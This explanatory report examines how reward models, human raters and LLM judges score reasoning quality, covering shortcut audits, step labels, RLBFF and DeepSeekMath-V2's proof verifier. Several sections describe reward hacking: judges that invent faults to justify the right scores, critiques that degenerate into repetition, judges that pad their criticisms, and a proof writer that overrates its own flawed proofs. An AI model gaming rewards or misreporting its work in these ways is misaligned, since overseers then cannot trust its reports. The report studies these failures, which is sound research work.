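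We can also roughly estimate *s* and *g* for each set of questions from the published figures, if we assume that sound solutions always give the right answer. The last three rows are for the 32-billion-parameter policy trained without the penalty.

| Questions | Judge of the reasoning | *s* | *g* | Sound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | Graduate students | 47% | 77% | 54% |
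| OpenMathReasoning | Graduate students | 54% | 85% | 58% |
| IMO | Graduate students | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-32B | 33% | 9% | 85% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% | 89% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | Qwen3-32B | 28% | 32% | 54% |

The policy reasoned soundly about as often on GPQA-Diamond as on the AIME, but its correct answers on GPQA-Diamond were much weaker evidence of sound reasoning. This is because unsound solutions there reached the correct answer about a third of the time, slightly more than the one in four expected from guessing among four options. AIME answers are much harder to guess because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

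A reward for reasoning steps can also create flawed positives. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. The policy learned to write down only high-confidence steps, and its progress stalled.

### Shortcuts that contain no errors

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead examines whether a model did the reasoning that the question was meant to test, or replaced the essential step with a search, a guess or a remembered formula. One chemistry question asked for the identity of a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it contains the stated 81% of metal by mass, and stopped. Every line was true, but the argument was incomplete because the model never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them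 out.

Some of their other cases are harder to call unsound. In one, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory they think the problem was testing. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. A developer who wants valid arguments should reward this solution, while one who wants the model to practise number theory might not.

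The audit covered eleven models. A panel of up to three language models, none of which judged its own solutions, flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

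Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. With those error rates, however, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of the solutions contained them. Below that share, its false alarms would outnumber its misses and it would overcount. The error rates evidently vary with the material, since the panel flagged almost nothing on easy problems, but the lower figures in the audit could still be too high or too low.

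The researchers also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had relied on shortcuts. On olympiad-level maths, a milder instruction raised this share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could evidently derive some of those answers properly but did not do so without the instruction.

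### Why the estimates disagree

Difficulty and the answer space explain much of the spread, including the contrast between MATH-500 and the IMO. Neither explains why *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of correct answers on GSM8K. GSM8K consists of school word problems with numerical answers, so models should rarely get them right by luck. The three models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper counted a solution as flawed if its reasoning score fell below 0.8, so the rate depends partly on that threshold. The worst model, Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged 69% across three sets of questions, possibly because it wrote longer solutions with more room for mistakes.

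The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. When Ren and colleagues gave the same 300 solutions to three judges with the same instructions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. They also ran a checker that looks for errors in individual steps. It flagged 53% of the correct solutions without a shortcut and passed 15% of those with one. A policy penalised for bad steps would therefore learn something different from one penalised for shortcuts, even if both penalties were called "reasoning quality".

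Newer models usually take fewer shortcuts, so older estimates may overstate the problem. On a fixed set of questions, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, which was also less accurate than version 4.7. Each family had its own judge, so the rates are not comparable between families.

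## What do people judge when they rate reasoning, and how does a model learn it?

People who rate a model's reasoning mainly judge whether it is correct, easy to follow, and has the right amount of detail. A reward model can learn these judgements from several kinds of label, but each kind records only part of the rater's opinion. Many developers use no human raters and take their quality labels from another language model or from the final answers.

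Some of the best evidence on raters' reasons comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 people compared pairs of responses and explained each choice in a sentence or two. For science, engineering and maths prompts, 62% of the explanations contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". About 57% contained a word about clarity or structure, and 34% a word about length or detail. The true shares are probably higher, because people can give the same reasons in other words. The responses came from models that were popular in August 2024, so the raters did not see the long chains of thought that later reasoning models write.

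### Five labels for one solution

Here is solution B to the dice question, written out in three steps:

1. Three throws total seven: 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4.
2. There are 36 throws, and ignoring the order halves that to 18.
3. The probability is 3/18, or 1/6.

| Form of label | What a rater might record | What it costs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | A is better than B | Reading two solutions | The reason, and whether either solution is sound |
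| Mark on each step | Step 1 right, step 2 wrong | Checking every step up to the first error | Whether the whole argument is complete and easy to follow |
| Score per criterion | Correctness 2 out of 5, clarity 4 out of 5 | Applying a written scale several times | Where the error is |
| Written critique | "Easy to follow, but there are 21 unordered throws, not 18" | Finding the fault and explaining it | Little, but training needs a number |
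| Yes/no answer to a principle | Clarity: yes. Accurate counting: no | One decision per principle | How serious the fault is, and any fault outside the principles |

Even marking individual steps requires judgement. One rater could mark step 1 wrong because six of the ordered throws total seven, while another could accept step 1 as a count of unordered pairs and mark step 2 wrong instead.

### Marks on each step

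The best-known step labels come from OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). Raters marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution. To qualify for the main phase, raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They stopped at the first negative step, so any later steps in that solution got no mark.

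The reward model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. Lambert explains that the loss ignores the model's output everywhere else:

$$L = -\sum_k \log P(\text{mark}_k \mid \text{question, steps } 1, \dots, k)$$

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If the model gave B's steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the solution would score 0.16. Multiplying also lowers the scores of longer solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a solution with five steps scores 0.90 and one with twenty scores 0.67.

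Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick one solution per problem from many attempts. The picks had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and maths exams, they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for picks made by a reward model trained on final answers. The step labels therefore helped to find correct answers. The researchers graded only the answers, so it is unclear whether the chosen solutions were better argued. They also did not use the scores to train a policy.

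PRM800K also has few solutions like B. The researchers showed raters convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these revealed the most about the reward model's mistakes. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, which limits the number of possible flawed positives.

Few later projects have collected step marks from people on this scale. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes expert step labelling as prohibitively expensive for large datasets. A common substitute is to have a model continue from each step many times and record how often it succeeds. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) derives labels this way, and when people reviewed 450 of them, they corrected 46. Agreement would probably have been lower if the reviewers had labelled the steps from scratch instead of checking existing labels. These labels also measure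 how likely the model is to succeed from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

Another substitute is to have a language model mark the steps. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information before answering, the researchers marked 50 solutions themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. They also had a stronger model review 500 samples, but only 10% of these were reasoning steps. The others were mostly searches and answers, so the review is weak evidence of how well a model marks reasoning.

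### Criteria and their weights

Scores for separate criteria show why a response did well, but a developer still has to combine them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model, ArmoRM, that predicts 19 scores and then calculates a weight for each from the prompt:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\bigr)$$

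Here $r_i$ is the score on criterion *i*, and the weights $g_i(x)$ depend only on the prompt *x*, are never negative and add up to 1. A small network learns the weights from pairwise choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The subtraction corrects for verbosity, because most of the scores rose with it. The researchers set each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average advantage of long responses, including any that came from better quality.

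The weights can change which of two versions of solution A scores higher. The long version lists all 36 throws and scores 5 for completeness and 2 for concision. The short version contains only the line "six of the 36 work" and scores 3 for completeness and 5 for concision. With weights of 0.7 for completeness and 0.3 for concision, the long version scores higher, by 4.1 to 3.6. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the short version does, by 4.2 to 3.2. A beginner might want the first set of weights and a mathematician the second.

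People weigh criteria differently depending on the situation. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied plans for repairing damage done by a language model that operates a computer, such as a private file shared in a public channel. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices, and drew eight criteria from the explanations. Another 230 people then scored 1,130 pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair.

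Li and colleagues estimated how much each criterion influenced the choice, and how that influence varied with the topic of the scenario:

$$\text{weight of a criterion} = \beta + \sum_i \gamma_i t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the share of topic *i* in the scenario. For focus, meaning how well a plan targets the core problem, the topic of cloud energy management had a $\gamma$ of 0.40. In a scenario wholly about that topic, this multiplies the odds of choosing a plan by a further $e^{0.40}$, or about 1.5, for each extra point of focus. Respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more in scenarios about urban routing. Overall, people preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones.

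A written rubric gives a judge the criteria but not how much weight each should get. Li and colleagues compared a rubric judge, GPT-4.1, with a reward model that had learned from the 1,130 choices, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Each chose among ten plans on 50 test tasks, and people then compared the results. On a scale like that of chess ratings, the reward model's choices scored 120 points above an agent with no such help, and the rubric judge's scored 75 points above it. The 45-point gap means that people would prefer the reward model's result over the judge's about 56% of the time. That advantage is small, but notable for so small a model. Li and colleagues attribute it to the learned weights, which fits their other results, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

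### How much do raters agree?

Two people who compare the same responses often disagree, and some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two people rated 130 of the pairs in the harm-recovery study, and their kappa was 0.15. If each plan won about half the time, they agreed on 57% or 58% of the pairs, when coin tosses would have agreed on 50%.

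Li and colleagues attribute the low kappa to real differences in values, because people disagree about which risks matter most. Careless rating would also produce a low kappa, but the labels can't have been mostly noise, since a model that learned from them made choices that other people preferred.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a far higher kappa, 0.890, using a version of the measure that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. But the researchers calculated it after filtering the ratings. Three to five people rated each pair of responses, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another, dropping the pair if even those were far apart. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would always give perfect agreement. The real raters used a six-point scale and were not guessing,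 but 0.890 still overstates how often people agree because it describes only the ratings that were kept. An earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), had low agreement at first and reached 0.706 for helpfulness after similar filtering.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), five people who had rated scientific texts said in interviews that most of the questions were subjective and hard to answer, except those about clarity. The questions can change the ratings too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people who had first checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors.

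A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this kind of disagreement. If 60% of raters choose solution A over solution B, it learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether all the raters find the two solutions nearly equal or two camps hold strong and opposite views.

### Length and layout

*HelpSteer3-Preference* instructed raters to ignore length in most cases and to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. The responses they preferred were still longer on average, by 9% for general prompts, 11% for science and maths, 19% for code and 4% for prompts in languages other than English. Longer responses can contain more useful information, so this alone does not prove a bias towards length.

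Style did affect the reward models trained on these choices. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the general, science and code choices, which were mostly in English, and another on the multilingual choices. When a correct and an incorrect response were both short, the English model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was longer, and to 54.9% when the longer response also had headings, bold type and lists. The multilingual model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%.

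Training a policy magnified the difference. A Llama model's responses on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, averaged 1,828 characters before training. They averaged 6,920 after training with the English reward model and 1,830 after training with the multilingual one. The labels had favored longer responses by 9% to 19%, but the policy trained with the English model wrote responses almost four times as long as before. When asked for a folk tune in a text notation, it added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. The researchers suggest that beginners might welcome these additions, and that many of the raters were beginners on such topics.

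The longer responses also got higher grades on MT-Bench, 9.24 against 8.81, but the grader was GPT-4 Turbo, and language models favour length too. Studies disagree on whether they favour it more than people do. *Polyrating* (2024) estimates that length raises a model's rating by 41 points with human judges and 48 with model judges. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards length and human experts the weakest. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered responses in several languages, found that people were slightly more biased towards length than models were.

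### Turning criticism into yes-or-no answers

NVIDIA's Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, or RLBFF (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026), tries to keep the reasons behind people's judgements, which are lost when they simply choose between responses. It uses yes/no labels because people use longer scales differently. For instance, people agree more easily on whether a response is concise than on whether it is "concise" or "very concise".

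*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from written critiques of 40,821 samples, each with one prompt and two responses. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions wrote the critiques. Each critique had to be 50 to 250 words long, and raters of science and code needed relevant qualifications. Raters could check facts online but could not use language models. The researchers kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most, and discarded responses on which even those three differed widely.

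A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then read each critique and listed the principles the rater had applied. For each principle, it had to quote the supporting words and mark whether the response satisfied it with "yes", "no" or "partially". A critique of B that reads "easy to follow, but it miscounts the unordered throws" would give "clarity: yes" and "accuracy of counting: no". In early trials without quotations, the model often invented principles. A program therefore compared each quotation with the critique and rejected 2.2% of the principles.

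The researchers also removed "helpfulness", which appeared only because every critique had to open with a verdict on it, and the 13.8% of principles that a response "partially" satisfied. They then made the largest cut by keeping a principle only if both of the other raters had raised a similar one. To match principles with different wording, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", they used an embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched. The most common were clarity, accuracy and relevance.

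Only about one principle in twelve survived the cut, which removes personal taste but also any fault that only one rater noticed. If all three raters praised B's clarity and only one spotted the false halving, the training data would contain the praise but not the error. This is a serious loss for reasoning, because most readers miss subtle errors.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels against the critiques, and the majority agreed with the label in 112 cases (88.9%). Agreement among the volunteers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.447, which is usually described as moderate. That description understates how often they agreed. If about 89% of their individual answers were "yes", two volunteers would agree 80% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.447 means that they agreed about 89% of the time. The volunteers checked only whether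 the labels matched the critiques, not whether the critiques were right.

The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". Its reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The reward is 0 when the probability of "Yes" is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero. The developer can also change the principle without retraining the model.

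Wang and colleagues describe RLBFF as a bridge between human feedback and verifiable rewards. Its reward model gives yes/no judgements, as a checker does, but RLBFF doesn't run a checker, and the model judges even accuracy without a reference answer. RLBFF is not itself a combined reward, but it could supply the quality score in one.

### Did the new labels help?

The researchers compared RLBFF with a Bradley–Terry model trained on choices between the same responses. They used three tests:

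- RM-Bench asks a reward model to tell good responses from bad ones in chat, maths, code and safety, and varies their length and formatting.
- JudgeBench asks it to tell correct from incorrect responses in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.
- PrincipleBench, which the researchers built, has 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a principle such as clarity or relevance and the other does not. Three people had to agree on each label.

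| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| RLBFF, a principle for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| RLBFF, "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9% | 70.9% | not reported |
| RLBFF, reasoning before each verdict | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

Most of RLBFF's gain on RM-Bench came from being less influenced by style. When the bad response was longer or had more formatting, RLBFF's accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. When the good response was longer or had more formatting, RLBFF did slightly worse. RLBFF did not improve on the Bradley–Terry model in maths, where it scored 81.9% to the Bradley–Terry model's 82.7% on RM-Bench and both scored 82.1% on JudgeBench.

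RLBFF also benefited from principles the researchers chose for each test category. Some choices are odd, such as "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. When RLBFF used one principle throughout, its lead over the Bradley–Terry model shrank to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. The multilingual Bradley–Terry model described earlier was trained on a fifth of the preference data and reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, slightly more than RLBFF with one principle. Choosing data with less length bias can evidently help as much on RM-Bench as changing the form of the label.

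The 2.1-point lead on PrincipleBench amounts to about ten pairs. The version that reasons first did best on the two tests of correctness and worst on PrincipleBench. It scored 79.7% on relevance, compared with 94.9% for the version that answers immediately. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason give most weight to correctness and too little to other qualities.

They also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, with the version that reasons first. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5. Some of this difference could come from the reasoning, which the Bradley–Terry model did not do. The grader was again a language model.

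### Who supplied the labels?

People wrote the critiques behind RLBFF, and mathematical experts graded proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2, a later DeepSeek model. Other systems that reward "quality" learned it from sources other than human judgements. HERO, the combined reward from Tao and colleagues, uses a reward model whose training labels were based on whether answers were correct. SophiaVL-R1, which reasons about images as well as text, and SCOPE-RL rely on another language model's judgements of reasoning quality.

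| System | What the label covers | Source of the quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Each step | People |
| RLBFF | Yes/no principles | People's critiques, converted by a language model |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Whole proofs | People with expertise in mathematics |
| ArmoRM | 19 criteria | People for some, GPT-4 for others |
| Reward model in HERO | Whole solutions | Correctness of the answer |
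| FAPO | First error in a solution | Another language model |
| SophiaVL-R1 | Quality of the reasoning | Another language model |
| SCOPE-RL | Quality of the reasoning | Another language model |

Labels based on answers would be the same for solutions A and B. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to prefer A only indirectly, if sound reasoning led to correct answers more often across the whole dataset.

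A language model can also label reasoning, but its ratings differ from people's. *Polyrating* found that readability raised a response's rating by 11 points with human judges and lowered it by 4 with model judges. Repetition lowered the rating by 4 points with human judges and raised it by 9 with model judges. A policy trained on a model's labels could therefore learn to write repetitive, hard-to-read reasoning that people would rate lower.

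According to *Play Favorites* (2025), model judges match people most closely on criteria where people already agree with one another. On disputed criteria, a single model still gives each response one label, so the resulting dataset doesn't show that people would have disagreed.

People are not always better judges than language models, though. In *Style Over Substance*, raters recruited online checked facts poorly, while experts and language models did better but still made mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a response with several major factual errors to a short, correct one, even after it had detected the errors.

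## Can expert grades train a judge of whole arguments?

Expert grades can train a language model to judge whole arguments, but the training has to check the judge's explanations as well as its scores. Otherwise the judge can give the right score and invent the faults that justify it. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs, is a detailed published example. Its developers started with grades from experts and, for the last two rounds of training, replaced them with labels from the judge itself.

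### An expert's grade as the reference answer

A proof has no final answer for a checker to compare, but an expert's grade can be used instead. The judge reads the proof and predicts the grade, and a program measures how far off the prediction is, much as a checker compares 6/36 with 1/6. An expert grades each proof once, and the program can reuse that grade for any number of training attempts.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs on three levels:

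- 1 if every step is correct and clearly shown
- 0.5 if the proof is generally correct but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if it has fatal errors or severe gaps.

A proof that relies on a result from a published paper must also prove that result to earn a 1.

The judge sees the problem, the proof and this rubric, but no reference solution. It writes a critique and then a score *s′*. If the expert's score was *s*, the judge's reward is

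$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains certain fixed phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. An expert would probably give solution B to the dice question a 0, because its count of 18 unordered throws is false and the answer depends on it. A judge would then earn 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1. The middle score is a safe guess, since it always earns at least half the reward.

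### Right scores with invented faults

Suppose that one critique of B points out that ignoring the order leaves 21 throws, not 18, and another complains that 3 and 4 do not total seven. If both end with a score of 0, both earn the full reward, although the second complaint is nonsense. Shao and colleagues recognised this loophole and had experts grade the critiques too, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. With these grades they trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, which decides whether the faults in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. The proof judge's reward became

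$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the critique. Because the terms multiply, a critique with a quality score of 0 earns nothing even if its score for the proof is exactly right.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality score of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the critique scores came from the meta-verifier, which was also used to reward the judge during training, so grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

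Rewarding only the verdict can also damage the writing. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to decide whether a proof is valid, a question that random guessing gets right about half the time. Critiques with loops, repeated phrases or abrupt verdicts sometimes ended with the right answer and earned the reward, so they became more common. In the runs that collapsed, the critiques often degraded severely within five to ten training steps of the first visible signs. The researchers added another language model that cancels the reward for malformed text. It doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented fault could still pass this check.

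### Comparing a critique with a person's

Another way to check a critique is to compare it with one that a person wrote about the same response. Wang and colleagues, who had found flawed critiques behind many correct choices between two responses, first tested several ways to do this on their 49 hand-labelled critiques, counting how often each method agreed with the labels:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
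|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the critique is correct | 36 of 49 | 24 of 49 | 13 of 49 |
| Share of all the person's points that the critique contains (recall) | 46 of 49 | 40 of 49 | 37 of 49 |
| Overlap between the main points of both critiques (F1) | 45 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Every model did much better when it could see the person's critique. The bottom two rows differ by only one or two critiques, which is too few to mean much. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini with F1 because it cost less than Gemini and because recall had caused trouble in training.

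The trouble with recall is easy to see from an example. Suppose that a person made two main points, and a judge lists ten, including those two. Its recall is perfect. Its precision, the share of its own points that match, is only 0.2. F1 combines the two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

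When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the judge learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Rewarding F1 worked for longer, but late in training the judge began repeating identical criticisms, so the researchers had to instruct GPT-5-mini to look for repetition.

The final reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 if the judge prefers the wrong response, and

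$$1 + \lambda \cdot R_{\text{critique}}$$

if it prefers the right one. Here $R_{\text{critique}}$ is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The judge gets no bonus for a good critique that ends in the wrong choice, because wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

A 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks. (The published average is 64.8%, but the seven published scores do not average to that.) It averaged 61.6% without the bonus and 62.8% when it received the bonus for any choice, right or wrong. The gain is modest but appeared on all seven benchmarks. Compared with a judge trained on choices alone, the judge also used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

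*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to university-level proofs. Experts with doctoral training read each proof to the end, because a trivial slip often comes before the mistake that ruins the proof. They separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. A language model then compared each judge's critique with the expert's analysis, and people agreed with 96.7% of these comparisons.

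In the comparison, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with a critique that agreed with the expert's. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had an inadequate explanation.

Kong and colleagues also trained a judge with and without a reward for its critiques, using about 2,000 expert annotations in the full system. In a held-out test, the judge rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and the judge also rewarded for its critiques rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid proofs. This supports using DeepSeek's approach with expert labels, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs.

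### Stretching a small supply of critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training samples that Wang and colleagues used had one. Adding the bonus only to samples with a human critique seems to be a bad idea. In a trial where half the samples had one, this gave worse results than never adding the bonus. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, since a good critique received a higher reward in one half of the data than in the other.

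They therefore trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique. They trained it on the samples where GPT-5-mini can compare that critique with a human one. For the remaining samples, MetaRM's prediction is the bonus, again only if the judge chose the right response.

MetaRM has to keep learning during training. A frozen version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, while a version updated at every step stayed accurate. In the trial, the updated version worked about as well as having human critiques for every sample. Wang and colleagues caution that MetaRM's standards come from one dataset and may not suit people with different preferences.

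### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting flaws

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the trained judge supplies the reward for a policy that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that a policy asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the judge easily found errors. They made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \bigl(0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, R_{\text{meta}}\bigr)$$

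Now *s* is the judge's score for the proof, *s′* is the policy's score for its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ grades the policy's written analysis of that proof.

Suppose that the policy writes solution B and the judge gives it 0. If the policy admits that the count of 18 is wrong and scores itself 0, it earns

$$0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times (1 - |0 - 0|) \times 1 = 0.24$$

If it claims a perfect score instead, it earns

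$$0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times (1 - |1 - 0|) \times R_{\text{meta}} = 0$$

The same formula gives the other cases, assuming full marks for the analysis whenever the policy's score matches the judge's:

| Judge's score for the proof | Policy scores itself the same | Policy gets its own score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 if it claims 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | at most 0.50 if it claims 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 if it claims 0 |

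Accurately reporting a proof's flaws never gets as much reward as a correct proof, so the policy has no incentive to write bad proofs and report their flaws. The self-assessment term matters most on problems that are too hard for the policy. If all eight proofs in a group score 0, a reward for the proof alone would give GRPO no learning signal. If four of the eight responses report their flaws and four claim a perfect score, the rewards are 0.24 and 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the whole update goes towards accurate self-assessment.

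"Accurate" here means agreeing with the judge. If the judge misses the error in B and gives B a score of 1, a policy that claims a perfect score can earn a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly reports the error and scores itself 0 earns 0.76. The reward would then train the policy to hide a real flaw.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) later kept most of this reward but dropped the self-assessment, reducing its weight from 0.24 to 0 and raising the other weight from 0.76 to 1. They still trained a strong proof writer, but they did not compare the two versions, so the value of including the self-assessment remains unclear.

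### Labels without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several critiques of each proof to speed up the work. They then automated the labelling:

1. The judge writes *n* separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the system runs *m* checks on whether the fault is real. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
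3. If at least *k* valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label. If no critique reports a real fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or drops out of the data.

Suppose eight critiques grade solution B. Five give it 1, three give it 0, and the checks confirm two of those three. If *k* = 2, the label is 0, but if *k* = 3, the proof goes to an expert or drops out.

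A majority vote among the eight critiques would have accepted B. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that majority votes barely improve error detection, and that rejecting a proof as soon as any check finds a fault works much better. If each check independently has a 20% chance of finding a given error, at least one of eight will find it 83% of the time, but a majority will find it only 1% of the time.

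Under strict rules, a single invented fault can make a good proof fail. DeepSeek's confirmation step is meant to prevent this by checking the faults that critiques report. But nothing checks a critique that reports no faults, so a flawed proof gets a label of 1 if every critique misses the error.

More critiques help only with errors that the judge sometimes detects. If each critique has a 5% chance of detecting an error, 64 independent critiques will all miss it about 4% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they will all miss it about 53% of the time.

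This process replaced people entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that it agreed well with experts in quality checks, but give no figures.

Experts did grade the finished system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

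The search for these proofs began with 64 candidates per problem and 64 critiques of each. The system then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64. The results are good evidence that the judge can guide a search to correct proofs, at least on contest problems. Shao and colleagues did not test the system without the meta-verifier or the automatic labels, so the results do not show how much either contributed.

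### Errors that every judge misses

Once people stop labelling, an error that both the judge and the policy miss can survive every round. This is a real risk in DeepSeek's design because the two models are closely related. The policy starts each round as a copy of the judge, and the next round's judge starts from a model that combines the skills of both.

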